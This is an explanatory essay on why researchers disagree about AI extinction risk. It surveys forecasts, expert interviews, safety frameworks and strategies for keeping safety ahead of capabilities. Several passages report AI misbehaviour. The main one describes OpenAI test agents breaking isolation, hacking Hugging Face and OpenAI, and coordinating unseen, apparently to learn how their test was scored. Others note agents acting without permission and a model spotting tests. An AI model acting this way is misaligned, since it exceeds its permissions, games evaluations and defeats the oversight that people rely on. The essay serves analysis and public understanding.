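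Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That is much more alarming than the 10% from AI Impacts' survey, which has no deadline and also covers disempowerment. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2050 was 1.1%, so his figure is at least nine times as high for a much shorter period. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in *Doomsday tech*, a report by the news agency AFP in Prothom Alo. He thinks the situation is controllable, but he too wants governments to regulate AI.

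Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He knows many of them, but this is his impression of his colleagues rather than a count of their views. "Could" can mean anything from a remote possibility to an even chance.

Other well-known researchers took his side. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Less than three weeks after Coxon resigned, Hinton, who has warned about AI since he left Google, put his name to the paper on an intelligence explosion.

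Even researchers who fear extinction disagree about how close the danger is. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, told AFP that such fears are not about current systems. He thinks people misusing AI are the greater risk for the next year or two.

The non-profit Palisade Research has recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and published twelve so far, according to SMARTmania. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. He says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one of the twelve from Anthropic, left the company because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

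Palisade admits that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon, so it is not a neutral interviewer. These are reasons not to average the estimates or treat them as typical of the companies. But unlike surveys, the interviews let viewers hear why someone gives a number and judge the reasons.

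### Are the warnings marketing?

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy, and the suspicion has lasted. AFP reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expected to go public soon, and that some skeptics think frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in. The charge is most plausible when a company loses nothing by giving the warning, as with the July letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse without slowing down.

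Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon, though, since he gave up his job and publicly called his employer irresponsible. A company that valued its employees' fears as publicity would also have little reason to keep them quiet. Yet current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

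Warnings can also hurt the companies. AFP reports that national security concerns have delayed recent releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies can expect more such delays as people grow more afraid of AI. Rich companies might still benefit from warnings if strict rules keep out smaller rivals, but that is a different theory from the one about impressing investors, and it would not explain why professors with no AI company to protect sign the same statements.

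In the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind sensibly encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. That is a reason to give her testimony less weight, but not to assume the opposite is true. In AI Impacts' survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or higher, and probably few of them worked at frontier developers. Marketing therefore can't be the main source of the concern, though it may amplify some warnings.

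Other critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and discrimination. They object to how much attention the warnings get, and they could be right even if every signatory is sincere.

### Assessment instead of signatures

The *International AI Safety Report* is based on published research and has to describe what experts dispute, whereas a petition is signed only by people who agree with its text. Governments agreed on the project at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. An international advisory panel gives feedback, but the writers decide on the content. The report does not recommend policies. Governments don't approve its text line by line, though they do approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that way.

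The report is much more cautious than the open letters, possibly because skeptics who contribute to an assessment can get their disagreement into the text, while a petition doesn't record those who refuse to sign. The 2026 edition concluded that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, and reported only wide disagreement about how likely a future loss of control is. The report therefore supports the claim that the risk deserves serious study, but not that development should slow down or that catastrophe is more likely than not.

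In October 2025 Bengio expressed his own opinion by signing the call to prohibit superintelligence. A few months later he published an assessment that does not recommend a prohibition, because it needed wording that a large and divided group could support. A chair with strong views may still influence what a report emphasises, and the panel only partly guards against that.

Assessment is also slow. The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the evidence in the 2026 report ends more than half a year before the attack. The report's judgement that AI systems could not yet undermine human control therefore predates the best-known case of AI agents escaping a test environment, and the next edition will need to reconsider it.

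## Why do well-informed researchers disagree?

The best-informed people on both sides know each other's arguments, and many of them expect similar technology. They disagree about how quickly AI would go from matching people to overpowering them, how far to trust a long theoretical argument, and how well society would respond. Some researchers are skeptical because they have never encountered the arguments for danger, but the available studies suggest that this explains little of the disagreement.

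### The case for high risk

The usual argument for danger is that a capable system with an unintended goal would gather resources and resist interference. Researchers who think the risk is high believe training can't reliably prevent this, because developers reward a model for its behaviour, and a model that has learned what testers want to see may behave just like one that has the aims they intended. Stuart Russell argues that machines should stay uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction.

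Oversight could also fail because the system is more capable than its overseers. Geoffrey Hinton often points out that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. A reviewer can check an AI system's work as long as she understands it, but a far more capable system could propose plans whose consequences she can't foresee.

Competition makes both problems worse, because caution costs developers money. One startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that holding a model back is expensive when AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors that revenue is growing.

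Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks an AI could endanger people without being hostile. He told CNN, in a 2026 story that Scripps News carried, that escaped AIs might have any goal that more computers would help them achieve. If they also had no reason to keep the planet habitable, he said, they would by default make it unlivable for people.

People who accept this argument still disagree widely about the odds. Soares thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the September paper that calls an intelligence explosion far from certain, and Russell says that fears of extinction are not about current systems. Part of the reason is that disagreements about individual steps compound. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each a 95% chance, assuming the earlier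 ones have happened, arrives at 77%. Someone who gives each a 60% chance arrives at 8%, even though both think every step is more likely than not.

### The case against

The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, and argue against treating it as a separate species. They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how we should treat it. In their view, power is what matters, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and people who use AI gain power too.

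Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of adopting and adapting to those products. He sees a big gap between models and products, so a sudden jump in a model's abilities needn't cause a sudden jump in its effects. This is convincing for hospitals and schools, which change slowly, but less so for AI companies' own research, where a developer can use a new model as soon as training ends. The gap also offers little protection against an AI system that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

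In *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, the blogger oliviahelens concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She thinks the better question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. She also argues that their predictions about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will.

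Yann LeCun argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, because a system that learns mainly from text doesn't acquire the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. Many researchers seem to share his doubt. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and one respondent wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. If LeCun is right, AGI will need a different method and may take longer, which would give researchers more time but wouldn't make AGI safe.

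Other critics ask how software would kill everyone. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told CNN that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions. The order, temperature and environment all have to be right, and one mistake can ruin the result. He added that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made a similar point about nuclear facilities, which are not connected to the public internet. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive.

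These obstacles are real, but the Stuxnet example also shows that people can help an attack get past them. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter system could trick a researcher into making a virus, and notes that scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run. Soares considers such details irrelevant because he thinks a superintelligence would find methods that people can't imagine.

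Xing calls that kind of appeal "handwaving", and he is right that it can't settle an argument. If an imagined AI can overcome any obstacle, no evidence about obstacles could count against it. Larsen's scenario is more useful because biologists can test parts of it, such as how much a model's advice helps someone trying to grow a virus.

### How soon would AI pull ahead?

In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too distant to be worth worrying about. But different views about how far away AGI is don't explain the split among people who have studied the question for longer.

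The Forecasting Research Institute ran its adversarial collaboration, a structured debate between opponents, in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the 11 concerned participants were all specialists. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned participants.

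The two groups disagreed about what would happen after that. The Institute asked when AI will displace humans as the primary force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many uncommon tasks would still require people.

The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. These estimates are much closer together than the groups' estimates for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The thousand-year question covers milder outcomes as well as a longer period, so the two groups may agree less about extinction than these figures suggest. Even so, many of the skeptics evidently don't expect people to remain safely in charge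 forever, though they do expect centuries in which to prepare.

Nobody can measure the interval between human-level AI and AI that dominates the world, because neither exists. Judging by chess, it could be short. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and within about ten years the best players had no realistic chance against the best programs. But progress may be slower in fields like disease research, where a system has to wait for cells to grow and can't practise against itself millions of times a day as a chess program can.

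The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more general version of this objection, arguing that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can rise without limit and that any intelligent system depends on knowledge that only observation and experiment can provide. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word. He expects later models to be more intelligent still and eventually to pass humans. Alexander's reply is enough to show that AI could pass humans, but Pinker's point about experiments still matters for how fast its lead could then grow. If AI systems made fast progress in a field that depends on slow experiments, such as drug development, skeptics would have good reason to move their forecasts earlier.

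### Does self-improvement run away?

The 25 interviews from August and September 2025 show that researchers can agree on a lot and still disagree about explosive growth. Twenty interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Yet 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about such growth.

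Computing power was the possible constraint mentioned most often, at 11 times, and five people mentioned data. Such bottlenecks matter because if experiments take up half the time in AI research and AI makes all the other work instantaneous, research only becomes twice as fast. For an intelligence explosion, AI would also have to make the experiments much quicker or find ways to need fewer of them.

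Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder for AI. One doctoral student said nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which makes it difficult to train a model to produce one. Two others thought the bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both.

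The interviewers also asked what would change people's minds. The student wanted to see an AI system propose a new way to refine models after their main training and show that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters. A researcher at a non-profit would be impressed by a system that trained a smaller model with very little human help. A researcher at a frontier developer was watching for AI with a "time horizon" of 40 hours, as measured by the non-profit METR, which means that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people 40 hours.

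Interviewees said the systems of the time could do software tasks lasting one or two hours. By May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Together with Anthropic's report that its AI systems lead about a quarter of its research and development, this shifts the evidence towards people who expected steady progress. Neither figure shows that progress is self-accelerating, which would require each generation of AI to shorten the time to the next by more than the growing difficulty of the research lengthens it.

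### Does misalignment persist in capable systems?

Field found that beliefs about AI fell into two clusters, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. But most people don't fit neatly into one cluster. In the sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, including many who didn't know the theory that predicts them.

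Optimists have a newer argument that language models may be better at interpreting human goals and values than earlier kinds of AI would have been, because they learn from human writing. Greg Kestin, a physicist, put this to Soares at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. It is a good reply to the fear that a machine would misunderstand an instruction and follow it literally, with disastrous results, but it doesn't address the worry that a system might understand what people want and pursue something else, as a con artist does.

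Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for evidence that might settle such questions. They proposed "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group will find that an AI system has developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said real demonstrations would sway them. The concerned group would worry less if no such capabilities appeared by 2030.

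Even so, the Institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would on average close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The most informative questions for each group were also mostly different. The concerned group's were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power.

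### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software, giving both groups a real incident to consider. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that they also hacked OpenAI itself and didn't alert any humans.

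The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI only found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

People who rate the risk as high see this incident as close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI didn't ask for an attack on another company. The agents were apparently looking for information about their scores, and they broke into other people's systems to get it. They also worked together, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out who was behind it. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the incident as one of the events that made politicians take warnings about AI more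 seriously.

Skeptics can accept all of this and still see the incident as a computer-security failure. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would have been during an unrelated task. Nobody died, and people regained control. CNN's story raises the question of how AI would get from attacking other computers to something like breeding and spreading a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity was badly prepared for catastrophic attacks long before AI's recent advances, so they would presumably want better defences whatever the agents' motives were.

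The incident is strong evidence that capable systems can still pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and that monitoring doesn't always catch them in time. That damages the argument that people would notice dangerous behaviour before it did harm. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would keep a harmful goal for months, resist correction or defeat a determined human response. It also doesn't clearly answer the 2023 question about copying and shutdown, because breaking into a company is a different ability. The best test of whether such demonstrations change minds would be to ask the same 22 people for new estimates.

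Texas Public Radio reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several other incidents in which agents used the internet without permission and took unapproved actions. It will be harder to blame such incidents on poor isolation alone if they continue after the companies have tightened security. If they become rare while models become more capable, that will be evidence that developers can train the behaviour away, although it could also mean that the models have become better at hiding it.

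### Would institutions react in time?

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangers from advanced AI. Past experience supports both views, since controls on dangerous materials seem to have kept chemical attacks rare, as Xing says, but societies have prepared poorly for pandemics.

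In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how governments failed to prepare for pandemics. In 2019 an international report warned that a respiratory pathogen could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should invest much more in resilience, and that warnings of extinction by AI are sincere but wrong.

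Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence also supports the people they disagree with. If governments wouldn't spend two dollars per person on a danger that has killed millions before, they may not act in time on one that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience is useful whether or not superintelligence arrives. According to oliviahelens's summary, they also think drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

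The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, has a related fear. He considers the concentration of power the greatest risk and wants many people to have access to capable AI, partly so that defenders can secure their own systems. He would reconsider if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His disagreement with the worried side is therefore partly about whether a single model could kill everyone, which would be a strong reason to limit access. People who doubt that it could will see the limits themselves as dangerous.

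The philosopher Carissa Véliz sees another reason for slow reactions. She told The Irish Times (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026) that the people who carry most of the risk do not make the decisions, and compared AI executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis.

Political attention has risen quickly since the summer. Soares said about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with just one. But the pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters. If governments adopt binding rules before a disaster, the worried side will have a reason to lower its estimates of the risk. Skeptics who rely on society to adapt should raise theirs if several more incidents pass without such rules.

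### Why the same evidence produces different numbers

Even if the two sides agreed on these points, they would still disagree to some extent, because they reason differently about events without precedent. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, and pointed out that humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the historical record doesn't show which one fits AI.

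The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics tended to distrust. In an online discussion of the results, one reader suggested that the concerned side needs a longer argument because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that this was probably true but that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

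A third reader noticed that the concerned group's own summary of its position began with the claim that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. If five steps each have an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 33% when catastrophe requires all five, but 67% when survival does. According to this reader, the skeptics left this point out of their summary of the concerned group's view, although the Institute found that both groups summarised each other's arguments well.

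Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can justify putting a number on the risk of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from 2024 that they republished in September 2026, they compare extinction forecasts with more reliable estimates. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because they understand the physics, and there is no comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that didn't come from a tested method. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

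Expertise in AI also covers only part of what an extinction forecast requires. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* says that most worried insiders know very little about the fields where they imagine the disaster starting. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN that few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of the industry, writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Jacob Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe but is partly outside his expertise on extinction. Conversely, a virologist may know little about what AI systems will be able to do in ten years.

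The press can make an uncertain estimate look firmer or more urgent than it was. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for "the next decade", but both she and The Irish Times describe it as a forecast for 2030, which shortens his timeframe by about six years.

Khlaaf objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. Hubinger's claim fails that test, because if humanity survives the decade, he can say that this was one of the 90% of cases in which things went well. But many steps in the argument can be tested, including whether AI systems resist shutdown and whether AI speeds up AI research. Khlaaf's objection is a reason to ask forecasters which test results would lower their estimates.

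In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers another explanation for the spread of estimates. If you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, the evidence supports a one in six chance of rolling a star but doesn't rule out four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly of this kind, because it comes from ignorance rather than chance. Two researchers could agree on every fact and still give very different probabilities if one reports the danger that the evidence supports and the other reports the danger that it doesn't rule out.

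### Do skeptics just not know the arguments?

Field concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. He describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling catastrophic risks overstated was only −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. (His abstract also states that only 21% of respondents had heard of the term. In fact, 21% said they knew it well or fairly well.)

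Safety researchers, who know these terms because of their jobs, may account for part of the results that look more impressive. Of the people familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. If all ten or so safety researchers knew the term and rejected the statement, excluding them would raise the 15% to about 25% and shrink the gap by more than a third.

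Field also tested whether reading changes minds. He randomly assigned each respondent to read a short text by Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The Harvard event gave its audience more time. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for 35 and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares paired the answers of 89 people who estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment both before and after the event. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

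| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

So hearing the case can make newcomers more worried, at least right after a talk by one of its best-known advocates. Some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with him, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were only two people.

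Before the event, people who had heard only a little about the arguments were about as worried as those who knew them well, and the average estimate was already about 50%. At least in this audience, people were worried before they knew the arguments well, and that worry was probably one reason they attended.

The adversarial collaboration is the strongest evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, more than twice as long as the median concerned participant. By the end, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they hadn't changed their estimates because of arguments they heard during the project. The Institute chose these people because they disagreed, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. But the skeptics show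 that someone can study the case for high risk closely and still reject it.

Taken together, the studies suggest that unfamiliarity with the subject lowers some researchers' concern, but also that people who already find the danger plausible seek the subject out. The second effect is probably larger among specialists. In Field's data, the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning. But a correlation isn't enough to conclude that a lack of knowledge causes either fear of AI or skepticism about the danger.

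### What people hear at work

The 2025 interviews suggest that workplaces are another source of disagreement. Interviewees from frontier developers said that colleagues regularly discuss self-improving AI and that their leaders encourage it. One thought they differed from academics mainly because they had seen first-hand how fast AI had progressed and remembered old objections that had turned out to be false. Academics described a culture where criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One academic said that anyone who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

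Academic and industry cultures could each mislead their members. Interviewees said that strong believers in AI often leave universities for frontier developers. More skeptical interviewees added that companies have a reason to exaggerate progress to investors. Academics who stay silent to protect their reputations make their colleagues' skepticism look more widely shared than it is. The interviews can't show how common these pressures are, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations.

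The adversarial collaboration similarly found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If researchers generally follow their colleagues' views in this way, opinion in each camp could stay the same for years and then shift quickly, and outsiders would struggle to tell how much of the shift came from new evidence.

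## How is safety research meant to stay ahead of capabilities?

Researchers who disagree about the odds of a catastrophe can still agree that a safeguard is most useful if it exists before the danger does. The four main strategies for building safeguards first are to speed up protective work, make development wait for safeguards, use AI to do the safety research, and slow capabilities down. Developers are trying versions of all four, but so far each depends on something nobody has secured, such as a reliable way to check an AI system's work or an agreement with rivals.

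### Speed up protective work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first strategy *differential technological development*. It rests on the idea that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. For example, the world would be safer if people learned to make vaccines in weeks first and to engineer viruses cheaply later, rather than the reverse. Governments and funders should therefore delay the most dangerous technologies where they can and put more money into protective ones.

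*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this to how long it would be worth delaying superintelligent AI. Each year of delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, but someone could also use that time to create another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. If safety research has diminishing returns, the second effect eventually outweighs the first. Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, each further year lowers it by half as much as the year before, and other technologies add 0.2 points a year. A third year of delay would then still be worthwhile, because it would lower AI risk by 0.25 points, but a fourth would not, because it would lower it by only 0.125. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The paper concludes that an extra year would probably help but that a delay of centuries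 would be unwise.

The nearest thing to an agreed list of what to speed up is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A committee that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell drafted it, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They sorted the work into three areas:

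- *Risk assessment* means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes better tests for dangerous abilities, and secure ways for outside auditors to examine a model without exposing it to theft.
- *Development* means specifying what a system should do, building one that does it, and verifying the result.
- *Control* covers what happens after release. People monitor the system, step in when something goes wrong, and prepare society for the changes AI brings.

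The list also identifies work that competitors could share with little downside. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, because a crash hurts the whole industry. Rival AI companies and countries could likewise share risk thresholds or testing methods.

A second conference in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which added society's resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown the limits of prevention. Its stated purpose is to attract enough investment for safety research to keep pace with capabilities, though it acknowledges that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Funding more research does not address that problem, because developers are not using what researchers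 have already found.

The main objection to this strategy is that for some dangers there may be no adequate protection to speed up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because the defences would have to work in every relevant field, and some future weapons may be much easier to use than to stop. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues, however, that governments and other large groups can usually use new technologies before small groups can, because the technologies are expensive at first and get cheaper with time. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, for example, needed a lot of money and the cooperation of many people, which a terrorist group could not have managed. If defenders generally get new technologies first, faster science could make the world safer overall.

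Defenders with early access to the best AI models have only a short head start, because models that anyone can download are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to the 2026 Consensus. That is enough time for a software company to fix many security holes, but not for a country to build many vaccine factories. Relying on this head start also assumes that the attackers are people with fewer resources than the defenders, so it does little to address the danger if the threat is the most advanced AI system itself.

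### Make development wait for safeguards

Developers can also promise not to go further until they have the right protections. A *safety framework* is a written policy that ties specified levels of capability to specified safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. A framework usually works like this:

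1. The developer describes a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a model dangerous.
2. It runs *evaluations*, which are tests of whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close.
3. If so, it puts the matching safeguards in place.
4. It makes a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A model reaches one of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for such a model include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic recommends that developers also make a "strong argument", its term for a safety case, that individuals and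 small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Safety cases get harder to make as models improve. At first, a developer can argue that its model couldn't sabotage anything important even if it tried. Once that stops being true, the developer needs evidence that it would notice sabotage, that the model has too little access to do much harm, or that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

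Anthropic also has a threshold for automating AI research, which a model reaches if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace is a high bar because progress compounds. If more computing power and better methods normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9), not 18.

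The whole sequence depends on the tests, so it gives no protection against dangers they miss, and the tests have become less reliable. The 2026 Consensus reports that when an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

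Anthropic changed the commitments in its framework in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean the company would pause if necessary. The table, based on Williams and Freund's comparison, shows the main changes.

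| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Anthropic implies that it will pause | No pledge to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by governments | Required for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model can do the work of an entry-level researcher | AI makes two years of progress in one |
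| Reports to the public | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every 3 to 6 months and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have been very expensive. The pledge had always been conditional, since a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place.

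Critics of voluntary frameworks can cite this episode as proof that companies keep such promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. Williams and Freund at first mostly disliked the change, especially the end of the pledge, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see the change more favourably because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also like that the new reports cover models Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

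The defence of the new policy also concedes that a voluntary framework can't hold a developer back for long when its rivals don't wait. Anthropic similarly writes in the policy that the best solution is probably for third parties with authority over all the relevant developers to decide which safety arguments are good enough.

### Use AI to do the safety research

If AI can speed up capabilities research, it may be able to speed up safety research too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this is supposed to work. Developers start with an AI system they have good reason to think isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. They use it to study how to make a slightly more capable successor safe. If the evidence that the successor is safe is good enough, it helps study the next system, and people hand over more of the work with each generation.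 The hope is that no single step is too large for the current system to manage.

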